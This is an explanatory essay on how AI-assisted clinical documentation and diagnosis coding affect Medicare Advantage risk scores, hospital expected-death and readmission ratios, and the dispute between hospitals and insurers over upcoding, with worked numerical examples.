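# AI-assisted diagnosis coding, risk scores and inflated expected outcomes

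## Diagnosis codes, risk scores and expected outcomes

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, pays private health plans more for sicker members. It also grades hospitals by comparing how many of their patients die or return within 30 days with the number a statistical model predicts. Both calculations use diagnosis codes, the standard codes (ICD-10-CM in the United States) that record a patient's conditions on a claim, or bill to an insurer. Hospitals, clinics and plans supply these codes themselves, and AI software now drafts many of the clinical notes and suggests many of the codes. The predictions Medicare uses to judge hospitals therefore depend partly on records that the hospitals' own software helps write. If the software records more illness, the plan earns more and the hospital's results look better against the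 prediction, even when no patient is healthier.

### From a visit to a payment

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), an explainer from the health policy research group KFF, uses an invented patient, Mr. Smith, to show how a diagnosis code can raise a plan's payment. Mr. Smith is 73, lives at home and belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that receives a set sum from Medicare for each member. He has type 2 diabetes and heart failure. He also meets the definition of morbid obesity, but no claim includes a code for it.

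Suppose a doctor diagnoses Mr. Smith with obesity at a visit and writes it in the note. The doctor, a professional coder or a program matches the diagnosis to a code, and the practice puts the code on the claim it sends to the plan. The plan includes the diagnosis in its encounter data, the record of services its members received, which it sends to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Plans also have two ways to collect diagnoses that no doctor put on a claim. One is a health risk assessment, a questionnaire or home visit that records a member's conditions, often without treating them. The other is a chart review, a search of existing medical records, which is how the plan in KFF's example finds Mr. Smith's obesity.

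AI is used at several points along this path. An ambient scribe listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note, sometimes with suggested codes. Chart-review software searches existing records for diagnoses to add or delete. In hospitals, clinical documentation integrity (CDI) software scans the chart and prompts clinicians to record a diagnosis more fully or more specifically.

To set payments, CMS sorts diagnosis codes into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), groups of related diagnoses that the payment model treats as one risk factor, so ten codes from the same category count once. Each HCC has a coefficient that measures the average extra spending associated with the condition among people in traditional Medicare, the government-run form of the program. A person's risk score is the sum of the coefficients for their age, sex and HCCs, and a score of 1 represents average spending.

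For 2026, CMS (2025) calculates every such score with a model it began phasing in two years earlier. The coefficients below are the ones CMS (2023) published for people over 65 who live at home and are not on Medicaid. They match KFF's except for heart failure, where CMS has 0.360 and KFF prints 0.336. The coefficients add up to KFF's stated total of 1.034 only with 0.360 (with 0.336, they add up to 1.010), so the misprint doesn't affect KFF's payment figures.

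| | Without the obesity code | With the obesity code |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70–74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications (HCC37) | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure (HCC226) | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity (HCC48) | none | 0.186 |
| Sum | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Risk score after both adjustments | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Yearly payment | $10,943 | $12,911 |

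CMS first divides the sum by 1.067, its normalization factor for 2026. Average scores drift after the year on which CMS built the model, and the division brings the average back to 1. CMS then cuts the result by 5.9%, the minimum that Congress requires because private plans record diagnoses more fully than traditional Medicare does. Without the obesity code, Mr. Smith's adjusted score is 1.034 ÷ 1.067 × 0.941, or 0.912. KFF's plan receives $12,000 a year for a member with a score of 1, so it gets $10,943 for him. The obesity code adds $1,968, or 18%.

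Neither column of the example contains a false diagnosis. Mr. Smith's health is the same in both, so he presumably needs the same care. But 0.186 may not be the right adjustment for him. CMS expresses its coefficients relative to a spending figure of $10,402, so 0.186 corresponds to about $1,935 a year in extra spending on traditional Medicare patients whose claims carried the obesity code. If doctors in traditional Medicare mostly code obesity when it is already causing health problems, a plan that searches every chart for it will collect the same amount for members who cost less.

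A code's effect on the risk score also depends on the rest of the record. Heart failure adds 0.360 to Mr. Smith's score and another 0.112 because he has diabetes, which together bring his plan about $5,000 a year. A fifth HCC adds 0.050 on top of its own coefficient, and a member with ten or more gets an extra 0.728. The hierarchies limit how much related codes can add. Cancer that has spread to the lung, liver or brain scores 4.209, but it replaces any lesser cancer category instead of adding to it. Sometimes a more detailed code adds nothing, as with diabetes, which scores 0.166 with or without complications.

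CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps the coefficients and the 5.9% cut for 2027 but raises the normalization factor to 1.079. CMS will also stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which a plan has not connected to a particular visit, except for members who switch insurers. Mr. Smith's obesity would then raise the payment only if the plan could link it to a visit. In January, CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Advance Notice* (2026) had also proposed re-estimating the coefficients from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending. CMS did not adopt that proposal, so the coefficients still reflect 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending.

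### From a claim to an expected death

Codes also affect a hospital's income, since Medicare's payment for a stay depends partly on the patient's diagnosis and severity of illness. But expected deaths and readmissions are calculated separately, with their own models.

To predict deaths after admission for heart failure, for example, an analyst fits a logistic regression to a large national set of such admissions. The model gives each recorded characteristic a weight and adds the weights up for each patient:

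z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is usually 1 if the record shows a given condition and 0 if it does not, and each b is the weight the analyst estimated for it. A second step turns z into a probability of death between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models* (Krumholz, Coppi and colleagues, 2019) ran the CMS models of the time on Medicare admissions from 2013 to 2015. In 12.1% of the 716,790 heart failure admissions, the patient died within 30 days. Patients' predicted risk ranged from 1.5% to 72.4%.

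A hospital's expected deaths are the sum of these probabilities over its patients. For example, a hospital might have 200 heart failure patients, of whom 100 have a predicted risk of 5%, 60 a risk of 15% and 40 a risk of 30%. Its expected number of deaths is 5 + 9 + 12 = 26. If 24 patients die, the ratio of observed to expected deaths, the O/E ratio, is 24 ÷ 26, or 0.92. A ratio below 1 means fewer patients died than expected. Adding a code with a positive weight to one patient's record raises that patient's predicted risk and the expected total, so the ratio falls even though the same 24 people died.

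A risk model should count a diagnosis such as kidney failure if the patient arrived with it, because that patient was at higher risk from the start. If the kidneys failed on the ward, poor care may be the cause, and counting the diagnosis would reward the hospital for harm. Hospitals therefore flag each diagnosis on the claim as present on admission or not. The models that Krumholz and colleagues examined used claims from the 12 months before the admission and the claim for the stay itself, minus diagnoses that might be complications. East's *QualityNet mortality basics*, a guide for hospital documentation specialists, calls present-on-admission diagnoses essential because they influence a facility's expected mortality rate.

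One test by Krumholz and colleagues suggests that much of the prediction rests on the hospital's own codes, and that the previous year's diagnoses add little once those codes are in the model. They scored models by the C statistic, the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as riskier than one who survived (0.5 is guessing). For heart attacks, a model that used only conditions the hospital had coded as present on admission scored 0.807, and adding the previous year's diagnoses raised the score to 0.810. The same addition raised the score from 0.744 to 0.756 for heart failure and from 0.773 to 0.783 for pneumonia.

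The same team found that models built from individual codes predicted death better than models built from groups of codes, and CMS has since moved toward individual codes. Starting with payments for fiscal year 2027, its measures of deaths after stroke and of complications after hip and knee replacement adjust for individual ICD-10 codes instead of HCCs, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026). The payment model still uses HCCs. Payment and quality models therefore have little in common beyond their use of diagnosis codes. The payment model predicts next year's spending, while the quality models predict whether a patient dies, returns to the hospital or has a complication. Mr. Smith's obesity code adds 0.186 to the risk score used to pay his plan, but its effect on a hospital's expected deaths depends on a different weight in a different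 model, which could be zero or negative.

Medicare's official ratios also differ from plain O/E in the numerator. They divide predicted readmissions, rather than observed ones, by expected readmissions. A small hospital's observed count is noisy because two or three unlucky cases can change it a lot. CMS therefore fits a hierarchical model, which estimates an effect for each hospital on top of its patients' own risks and pulls that estimate toward the average when the hospital has few cases. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, defines predicted readmissions as the number anticipated given a hospital's mix of patients and its own effect on readmission, and expected readmissions as the number for the same patients at an average hospital.

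MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, pointed out that the readmission penalty formula therefore does not directly use the observed number of readmissions. That number still matters because the hospital effect comes from it. CMS multiplies the ratio by the national observed rate to get the rate that patients see on Medicare's comparison website, so a ratio of 1.05 and a national rate of 20% would give 21% (Quality Reporting Center, 2023). The mortality measures work the same way. A hospital effect above the average raises predicted deaths and therefore the published death rate (Quality Reporting Center, 2017). In both the plain and the official version, the denominator comes from coded diagnoses.

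### Who uses the ratios

CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, which began in October 2012, ties Medicare payment directly to readmissions. It computes a ratio for each of six conditions and procedures: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and hip or knee replacement. A poor result reduces the hospital's payment for all its Medicare discharges that year, including those for unrelated conditions. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) adds sepsis to the list starting in fiscal year 2030.

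CMS also publishes death rates and uses them in a program that withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to performance. The 2026 rule adds Medicare Advantage patients to five of the mortality measures, first in public reporting and later in that program. In August 2025, HealthLeaders reported a similar plan for the readmission penalties. CMS's reason, that more than half of Medicare beneficiaries are now in private plans, is sensible. But the change also means that some of the patient histories used to calculate a hospital's expected deaths could come from plans that earn more for every additional HCC. The rule also shortens the measurement period from three years to two, so any change in coding habits will show up in the results sooner.

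Private scorecards use the same arithmetic. Vizient, a company that compares hospitals' performance, holds data on more than 1,300 hospitals and ranks over 1,000 each year. Its database adjusts mortality, length of stay and direct cost for each patient's risk, according to UT System's *Vizient Data*. Premier's *QualityAdvisor Methodology Guide* (2025) describes the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratios that Premier, a competitor of Vizient, reports to its clients. Premier's national ranking, *15 Top Health Systems* (2026), uses present-on-admission codes in its risk models for mortality, complications and length of stay.

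Hospitals quote these ratios to the public, sometimes imprecisely. The American Hospital Association's *Hospitals Continue to Improve Performance on Key Patient Safety Measures* announced that patients in the second quarter of 2025 were "nearly 30% more likely to survive than expected" compared with late 2019. A 30% fall in the ratio means 30% fewer deaths relative to the prediction, but a much smaller change in the chance of survival. If a model predicts three deaths per 100 patients and two occur, survival is 98% instead of the predicted 97%.

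Even so, *Hospital mortality, infection rates improve despite rising acuity* (Bean, 2026) reports that Vizient's mortality index, its name for the O/E ratio, fell from 0.97 in 2019 to 0.65 in 2025. Vizient attributed the drop to better clinical reliability and care processes, and said patients were getting sicker over the same period. Its evidence for sicker patients is a 5% rise in the case mix index, the average payment weight of a hospital's cases, but that index also depends on coded diagnoses.

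The AHA's *New Analysis Connects Better Outcomes for Hospitalized Surgical Patients* draws a similar inference about surgery, taking a sharp rise in expected deaths as proof that patients were arriving in worse health. Fuller coding of equally ill patients would also raise expected deaths. Vizient's own *There's No Easy Button For Improving Risk-Adjusted Mortality* acknowledges this connection, listing expected mortality as a way to improve a hospital's ratio and labeling it "coding and documentation". Across 102 academic medical centers in 2019, however, expected mortality correlated only weakly with risk-adjusted mortality, as did every other factor Vizient tried.

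## Two accounts of why recorded illness is rising

Hospitals and insurers agree that medical claims now describe sicker patients than they did a few years ago, but they disagree about why. *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an analysis by Blue Cross Blue Shield's national association, in which the share of its insurers' hospital patients billed as medically complex rose from 37% at the start of 2023 to 40% at the end of 2025. Hospitals, many clinicians and the makers of coding software say that patients really are sicker and that older records left out much of what was wrong with them. Insurers, congressional investigators and Medicare's payment watchdogs say that organizations with a financial interest in finding more codes have become better at finding them.

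### Records that left things out

Doctors often treat more problems than they code. Dashevsky (2026), in *How Ambient AI Scribes Are Changing Medical Coding Intensity*, gives the example of a patient with a chronic cough, slightly low sodium and a recently changed diuretic. The doctor manages all three but may code only one. Hospitals employ documentation staff to find the uncoded problems afterwards, which is slow and uneven. An ambient scribe can catch them at the time, and Dashevsky, a physician, considers codes captured during the visit more accurate than codes from a chart review two weeks later.

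Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, also describe under-documentation as common, although they worry about a coding arms race. Clinicians short of time leave out conditions a patient has had for years, or describe a condition too loosely for the coding rules. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that companies selling the tools say they are correcting years of such omissions. The companies blame the billing system, rather than AI, for rising costs.

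On this view, a higher bill can pay for care that the hospital was already giving. A hospital that monitors a patient's kidney disease during a stay for a hip operation does the extra work whether or not anyone codes the disease. If the code was missing, a tool corrects the bill by adding it. A complete list of conditions may also help the next clinician who opens the record. Dai and colleagues suggest that better capture of chronic conditions could lead to earlier treatment and better outcomes, but they cite no study that found this.

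The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) gives the hospitals' official position. The AHA calls the claim that AI has raised coding intensity "unsubstantiated" and offers other reasons for the rise in codes. The population is aging and chronic disease is becoming more common. Simpler cases have moved to outpatient care, so hospital inpatients are sicker on average. Coding rules have also changed and now produce more specific and more severe codes.

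The move to outpatient care could explain a rise as large as the one in the Blue Cross figures. Suppose 37 of every 100 admissions are complex. If 7 or 8 of the other 63 move to outpatient care, the same 37 complex cases make up 40% of the remaining admissions (37 ÷ 92.5). The share rises even though patients are no sicker and coding hasn't changed. An analyst could test this by counting complex admissions per 1,000 insured people, which would stay flat if the outpatient shift were the whole explanation.

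The AHA's evidence that patients are sicker is weaker. The AHA cites the case mix index, which depends on coding. It also attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker, more complex patients, without explaining in the fact sheet how it measured complexity.

The AHA's position is also hard to reconcile with the clinicians' argument. If doctors have been leaving out real conditions, an accurate tool should raise the number of codes. Yet the AHA credits AI with better accuracy while disputing that it has raised coding intensity. The AHA also calls human validation "essential" for catching the software's mistakes. Dashevsky doubts that doctors do much of this checking. Most physicians sign the note but never see the final codes, and they often don't review what a claim bills before it goes out.

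The AHA also accuses insurers of inflating diagnoses. It says they "want it both ways", with members who appear sicker when Medicare sets the plans' payments and healthier when hospitals send in their bills. It cites a federal settlement, a state lawsuit and MedPAC's 2025 estimate that upcoding, or coding patients as sicker than they are, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the insurers' record is no reason to think that hospitals code more carefully. If anything, it suggests that organizations find more diagnoses when each one increases their payments.

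### A search for what pays

The rival account is that organizations buy the software to increase revenue, and so have reason to aim it at the diagnoses that pay the most. Ambience Healthcare, which sells an ambient scribe, said in a 2025 funding announcement quoted by Dai and colleagues that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance", meaning billing and collection. One vendor that Dashevsky mentions advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician.

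Robert Resnik, an internist who has lectured on Medicare risk adjustment for 15 years, makes a similar complaint in Medical Economics' *Can AI rescue physicians from Medicare's documentation arms race?* (2026). Resnik writes that the incentive is "more codes," not "more accuracy". Doctors get prompts to relabel a patient's past problems as current, and outside vendors offer to search old notes for any code that counts toward an HCC. Resnik also observes that two patients with similar illnesses can have very different risk scores because one doctor keeps a short problem list and the other uses a template that pulls in every past diagnosis. This supports both accounts, since the short list may be incomplete and the long one may be out of date.

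The same incentive discourages deleting diagnoses. Proskauer, a law firm, describes accusations that plans and medical groups ran one-way reviews, in which staff search records for diagnoses to add but do not check whether existing ones should be removed. In a 2011 whistleblower suit that is still in court, Benjamin Poehling, a former UnitedHealth finance director, accused the company of doing this.

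A review that only adds missing diagnoses can inflate the total even if every diagnosis it adds is true. Suppose a plan's records are missing 100 real diagnoses and contain 100 false ones. Correcting both kinds of error doesn't change the total, but adding only the missing diagnoses raises it by 100. An auditor who looked only at the new codes would find nothing wrong.

### The Senate report on UnitedHealth

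In January 2026, the Republican staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee applied this account to a single company in *How UnitedHealth Group Puts the Risk in Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment*. UnitedHealth owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, which covers more than 8 million people in the program. The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, obtained more than 50,000 pages of company documents, including training materials, software documentation and audit tools. According to Healthcare Dive, the staff concluded that UnitedHealth captures more diagnoses than any other Medicare Advantage insurer and has made risk adjustment "a major profit centered strategy".

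According to Sen. Chuck Grassley's staff, UnitedHealth sends nurses to members' homes, employs coders to search charts a second time and pays outside doctors to assess patients for certain diseases. *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth's Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage System* also gives examples of company guidance that requires little evidence for some diagnoses. Under this guidance, clinicians can diagnose physical dependence in a patient who takes opioids for pain exactly as prescribed and has never had withdrawal symptoms. UnitedHealth can then use codes that apply to moderate or severe opioid use disorder. The company taught clinicians that they could generally diagnose dementia from two of four signs, such as memory problems and disorientation, whereas the Alzheimer's Association recommends a full evaluation after a positive screen.

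Software can make a mistaken diagnosis hard to remove. UnitedHealth's system sometimes fills in alcohol dependence automatically. The company's guidance is to record past dependence as "alcohol dependence, in remission", so a mistaken entry could stay on the patient's record permanently if the clinician does not replace it with a more suitable diagnosis.

AI is secondary in the Senate report, whose most detailed examples are instructions to human clinicians. Becker's, in *UnitedHealth*, lists AI-assisted chart reviews among the "aggressive strategies" the staff found, alongside home visits and physician bonuses. Fierce Healthcare's *Senate report dings UnitedHealth's MA risk adjustment policies* describes a large data and AI operation for capturing diagnoses. When CMS stopped paying for some codes, UnitedHealth found new opportunities among the remaining ones. The company also sells these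 insights to other plans, so its response to a new rule can spread through the industry. Proskauer notes that the staff also warned about potential misuse of AI tools.

The documents show what UnitedHealth taught its clinicians to look for, but they can't show how many members received a diagnosis they should not have had. BenefitsPRO's *Senate committee probes UnitedHealth Medicare plan risk scoring, finds no fraud* (2026) reports that the investigation did not find fraud. UnitedHealth disputes the staff's description of its coding and says government audits have shown that its programs are compliant.

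One finding suggests that payment affects diagnosis. CMS removed dementia from its payment model in 2014, partly because of concerns about upcoding, and restored it in 2020. Researchers found that the rate of new dementia diagnoses in Medicare Advantage then rose by 11.5% relative to traditional Medicare. Some of those patients may have had dementia that no one had looked for before, so this result fits either account.

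### The insurers' case against hospitals

Insurers make much the same accusation against hospitals. The Blue Cross analysis estimated that the increase in complex cases cost $942 million between 2023 and 2025. About $653 million of that came from secondary diagnoses (conditions other than the main reason for the stay) that moved a claim into a higher-paying category. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association as explaining that AI would be good at finding these diagnoses because some "may be derived from single laboratory values".

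The association's main evidence against these diagnoses is that patients' care did not change to match them. In *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, it argues that hospitals that code conditions without treating them "may be paid for care that was not delivered". The AHA replied that the September analysis lacked context.

However, unchanged treatment is consistent with both accounts. Suppose 100 patients have a condition and doctors treat all of them, but only 60 have the code. A better tool raises the number of codes to 100 while treatment stays the same, which is what hospitals say is happening. Now suppose only 60 patients have the condition and get treatment, and the tool adds the code for 40 others. Codes again rise from 60 to 100 while treatment stays the same. The share of coded patients who get treatment stays at 100% in the first case but falls to 60% in the second.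 That share would be more informative than total treatment, at least for conditions that usually need treatment.

*Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports another argument from Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, who asked why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge from the other. Hashmi allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought "technology-enabled upcoding" was more likely. A gap between such hospitals is evidence that aging and chronic disease don't fully explain the rise in recorded illness, but one hospital may have started correcting its records earlier than the other.

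### Who gains from a code

Insurers have financial interests on both sides of this dispute. In Medicare Advantage, a new diagnosis can raise the plan's income. Mr. Smith's obesity code, for example, raised it by $1,968 a year. If the same note lets the doctor bill the visit one level higher, the plan might pay another $10 to $40, by Dashevsky's figures. An insurer that covers a company's workers pays the higher bill but gets no extra Medicare payment, so it has more reason to object to the note.

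This may explain why an insurer can complain about hospitals' coding while searching for codes itself. BenefitsPRO reports that UnitedHealth sues providers when it thinks they make patients look too sick. Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, told investors about emergency patients with a fever who "all of a sudden all have sepsis", according to PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War*.

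Hospitals and doctors gain most directly from recording more diagnoses when they are paid for each visit or stay. When a diagnosis raises a Medicare Advantage risk score, the extra money goes to the plan first, and Dai and colleagues point out that the doctor benefits only if the plan's contract requires it to share the increase.

Some insurers have responded with downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower level than the doctor billed. Cigna announced a policy, due to start on October 1, 2025, that covers office visits and consultations at levels 4 and 5, the most complex. The company said it might lower a visit by one level when information on the claim did not support the higher one, according to a letter from the American Medical Association (2025) asking it to withdraw the policy. Cigna looks for doctors who consistently bill high levels for visits whose main diagnosis and other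 claim details suggest a lower one, according to Cantrell (2025) in *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*. Cigna expected the policy to affect about 3% of eligible claims, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*.

DecisionHealth's *E/M* (2026) says Cigna's policy took effect on October 1, but the American Academy of Sleep Medicine says Cigna agreed to pause it. Cantrell mentions a pause only in California. Dai and colleagues report similar reviews at Aetna Better Health.

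The AHA objects that insurers often downcode without looking at the medical record, which forces hospitals and doctors into costly appeals. Lowering the billed level of a visit also saves the insurer money without correcting the diagnoses, because doctors bill visits with a separate set of codes that do not enter risk scores or expected deaths. A Medicare Advantage plan could cut the doctor's payment for a visit and still send Medicare the diagnoses from it.

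Dai and colleagues expect this contest to leave latecomers worse off. As more providers record more illness, insurers will cut their base rates and CMS will reduce payments for higher risk scores. A clinic that never bought the software would face the lower rates without having had the earlier gains. So even a hospital that doubts the value of the extra codes has a reason to buy the software.

While the two sides adjust, taxpayers bear the cost in Medicare Advantage, and employers and workers bear it in commercial insurance. The consulting firm PwC forecast that employers' medical costs would rise by 9% in 2027 and named AI-assisted documentation as one of the largest drivers, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). But labor and supplies still account for more of the increase, one of PwC's authors said in a comment relayed by Fortune (2026).

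### Where the accounts part

The AHA does not accept that the tools have raised recorded illness, but others on the hospital side do. Blue Health Intelligence, a data partner of the Blue Cross association, attributed $2.3 billion in spending to AI-enabled coding. A provider expert cited by HFMA (2026) said the increase reflected more accurate documentation, and the analytics company Trilliant Health has interpreted a rise in high-level office visits similarly. Aging and the shift to outpatient care affect hospitals with and without AI, so a fair test would compare hospitals that adopted the tools with similar ones that did not.

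Whether an added diagnosis is correct depends partly on the standard used for making it. Some codes may describe an illness the patient never had. Others describe a real but minor finding, such as one abnormal laboratory value, or rest on a loose definition, as in UnitedHealth's opioid guidance. A hospital and an insurer could agree on the laboratory result but disagree about coding it, with the hospital saying the code corrects an omission and the insurer calling it upcoding.

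The two sides argue mostly about money and much less about outcome ratios. Added codes can lower an O/E ratio either by correcting one that was unfairly high or by exaggerating how sick patients are. A falling ratio is therefore no evidence for one account over the other. Even accurate codes can distort a comparison with hospitals that still record less.

The two accounts also differ on whether an audit can tell a real illness from an exaggerated one. Becker's reports that, according to UnitedHealth, medical records support 97% of the diagnoses from its home visits. The consulting firm FTI reviewed the codes but did no clinical validation, which checks whether a patient met the medical criteria for a diagnosis. In Payer Perspectives' *UHC's HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question*, a company spokesperson said this was consistent with RADV audits, in which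 Medicare checks a plan's diagnoses against its members' medical records. A Brown University researcher objected in the same article that the review left open whether the diagnoses were needed. If a doctor follows UnitedHealth's opioid guidance and writes "physical dependence" in the note, the code matches the record, so this kind of check would presumably pass it.

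## How extra diagnosis codes lower an observed-to-expected ratio

Even accurate codes can distort a comparison between hospitals, because analysts estimate a risk model's weights from past records, which reflect how doctors recorded illness at the time. If one hospital then starts recording conditions that others still leave out, the model predicts more deaths for its patients than for identical patients elsewhere. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) treats this as a case of the "constant risk fallacy", the mistaken assumption that a recorded risk factor indicates the same risk in every hospital.

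### From one code to a lower ratio

Expected deaths are a sum over patients, so the derivation starts with one of them. If z is the total of the patient's weights, e^z is the odds of death, meaning the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. A new code with weight b turns z into z + b. Since e^(z+b) is the same as e^z × e^b, the code multiplies the odds by e^b. A weight of 0.69, for example, doubles them. If p was the old probability, the new one is

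p′ = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b)

A hospital has 10,000 patients, each with a 2% predicted risk of death. Its expected number of deaths is 200, and 200 patients die, so its O/E ratio is 1.00. If the hospital adds a code that doubles the predicted odds of death to the records of 1,000 patients, their odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0408, and their predicted risk rises from 2% to 3.92%. Expected deaths are now 9,000 × 0.02 + 1,000 × 0.0392, or 219.2. The ratio falls to 200 ÷ 219.2, or 0.91, so the hospital appears to have prevented 19 deaths even though the same 200 patients died.

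The calculation gives the same result whether or not the 1,000 patients have the condition, but the result depends on how sick they already look. Doubling the odds raises a 30% risk to 46%, a gain of 16 percentage points instead of 1.9, so about 120 such patients would add as many expected deaths as the 1,000 in the example.

The same change also lowers a high ratio more than a low one. The 9.6% rise in expected deaths would lower a ratio of 1.20 to 1.09, but a ratio of 0.80 only to 0.73. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) proves that raising the expected death rate for a group of patients always lowers the ratio of a hospital that treats them, and that the drop is larger if the hospital's ratio is high or its overall expected mortality is low.

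Some models sort patients into groups instead of adding up weights. *Hospital implementation of health information technology and quality of care* used 3M software that divides each type of hospital stay into four levels of mortality risk. Each patient's predicted risk is the death rate of a large reference population at that level. In such a model, an extra code has no effect unless it moves the patient up a level, in which case the predicted risk jumps.

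A hospital can find the codes that matter to a risk score without knowing the vendor's formula. Shine (2012), in *Risk-Adjusted Mortality*, describes a spreadsheet that finds them using the hospital's own patient data. Two commercial systems had sorted the patients by predicted risk, and Shine looked for conditions that became much more common from one risk level to the next. The two systems shared 18 of the 25 conditions with the steepest increases, including acute kidney failure, heart failure and acute respiratory failure. The method can't distinguish a condition that raises the predicted risk from one that is just more common in high-risk patients. Shine wanted hospitals to stop missing important diagnoses, but acknowledged that a hospital with such a list might also overcode them.

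### Refitting the model

The obvious remedy is to refit the model to newer records. Premier does this every year for its clients, and its *July 28, 2025 Release Notes* (2025) announced new calibrations for mortality, readmissions, complications, costs and length of stay.

In the simplest kind of refit, an analyst scales all the predictions so that total expected deaths equal total observed deaths. If we add to the example a second hospital, identical to the first except that it has not changed its coding, it still has 200 observed and 200 expected deaths. The two hospitals together have 400 observed deaths and 419.2 expected, so the analyst multiplies every prediction by 400 ÷ 419.2, or 0.954. Expected deaths fall to 209.2 at the first hospital and 190.8 at the second. The ratios become 0.96 and 1.05, so the hospital that did not change its coding now looks worse than average.

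Scaling removes the average gain by bringing the two hospitals' combined ratio back to 1.00. The first hospital's ratio is still 9% below the second's, as it was before the refit, because the analyst multiplied both denominators by the same number.

The second hospital's loss depends on how many other hospitals add codes. If only one hospital in a thousand adds codes, the national total barely changes, and that hospital keeps almost all of its improvement to 0.91. Roessler and colleagues also find algebraically that a hospital with a negligible share of the patients has little influence on the benchmark, even when the benchmark includes its own data. If half the hospitals add codes, the ratio for each of the others rises to 1.05. If all of them add codes to the same extent, scaling returns every hospital's ratio to 1.00.

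If the model isn't refitted, the average ratio can drift down for years. Vizient's index fell from 0.97 to 0.65, presumably measured against an older benchmark, because a model refitted every year to the same hospitals would have kept their overall ratio near 1. Fuller coding could explain part of a fall like that.

### When milder cases get the code

An analyst can also re-estimate the weight of each code to account for changes in which patients receive it. Doctors who code a condition only when it causes trouble will mostly code severe cases. If software then prompts them to code every case, they add milder ones, and the average risk of patients with the code falls. Shine predicted this, writing that when hospitals report a condition more widely because it raises predicted risk, it "will enhance risk less".

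A second invented example shows what re-estimating the model can and can't fix. Hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients with severe kidney disease and a 10% risk of death, 1,000 with mild kidney disease and a 4% risk, and 8,000 other patients with a 1% risk. Each hospital has 100 + 40 + 80 = 220 deaths. At first, both code only the severe cases. A model fitted to these records predicts a risk of 10% for patients with the code and 1.33% for everyone else.

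Hospital A then codes its mild cases too. All 1,000 new codes are correct, but the model assigns these patients the 10% risk it learned from severe cases. It still predicts 1.33% for the patients without kidney disease, and because that figure already includes the deaths of mild cases, the model counts part of their risk twice. Hospital A's expected deaths rise from 220 to 307.

| | Hospital A's ratio | Hospital B's ratio |
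|---|---|---|
| Both code only severe cases | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A adds mild cases, old weights | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| A adds mild cases, new weights | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Both code all cases, new weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Re-estimating the weights sets the code's risk at 8%, the average across both hospitals. That is too high for A's mixture of severe and mild cases, whose death rate is 7%, and too low for B's severe cases, whose death rate is 10%. The relative gap between the hospitals' ratios barely shrinks. The two ratios match again only when B also codes its mild cases.

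The model predicts risk better when both hospitals code all cases than when they code only severe ones, with a C statistic of 0.72 instead of 0.68. The code now indicates less risk, but the model can separate patients with mild kidney disease from those with none. This also makes comparisons fairer between hospitals whose patients differ. If one hospital treats many more mild cases and neither hospital codes them, the extra deaths raise that hospital's ratio. So a lower ratio after better coding sometimes corrects an unfair comparison.

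Dilution can happen without any change in diagnosis coding. Mohammed and colleagues give the example of a hospital that often admits the "walking wounded", people who are not seriously ill, as emergencies. These patients are correctly recorded as emergency admissions, but the model's risk estimate for such admissions is based on hospitals that admit sicker people, so the model predicts too many deaths.

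### How large the distortion can be

Mohammed and colleagues also worked through an extreme case of undercoding. Two hospitals each admit 1,000 patients at each of seven levels of comorbidity, meaning illness besides the main diagnosis, and each has 1,500 deaths. One records every patient correctly. The other records many patients as healthier than they are, placing three-quarters of those at the fourth level, for example, in one of the three levels below it. The second hospital's expected deaths fall from 1,500 to 743. On the English scale, where 100 means as many deaths as expected, the hospitals score 100 and 202. A simple count of deaths would have shown that they performed equally well.

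Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) replied in *Monitoring mortality* that this example was extreme and artificial. They worked at the Dr Foster Unit, which developed the English ratios. They accepted that poor coding affects the ratios but thought the important question was by how much. In *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, leaving comorbidity out of the English model changed the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16% of hospital trusts, which supports their position.

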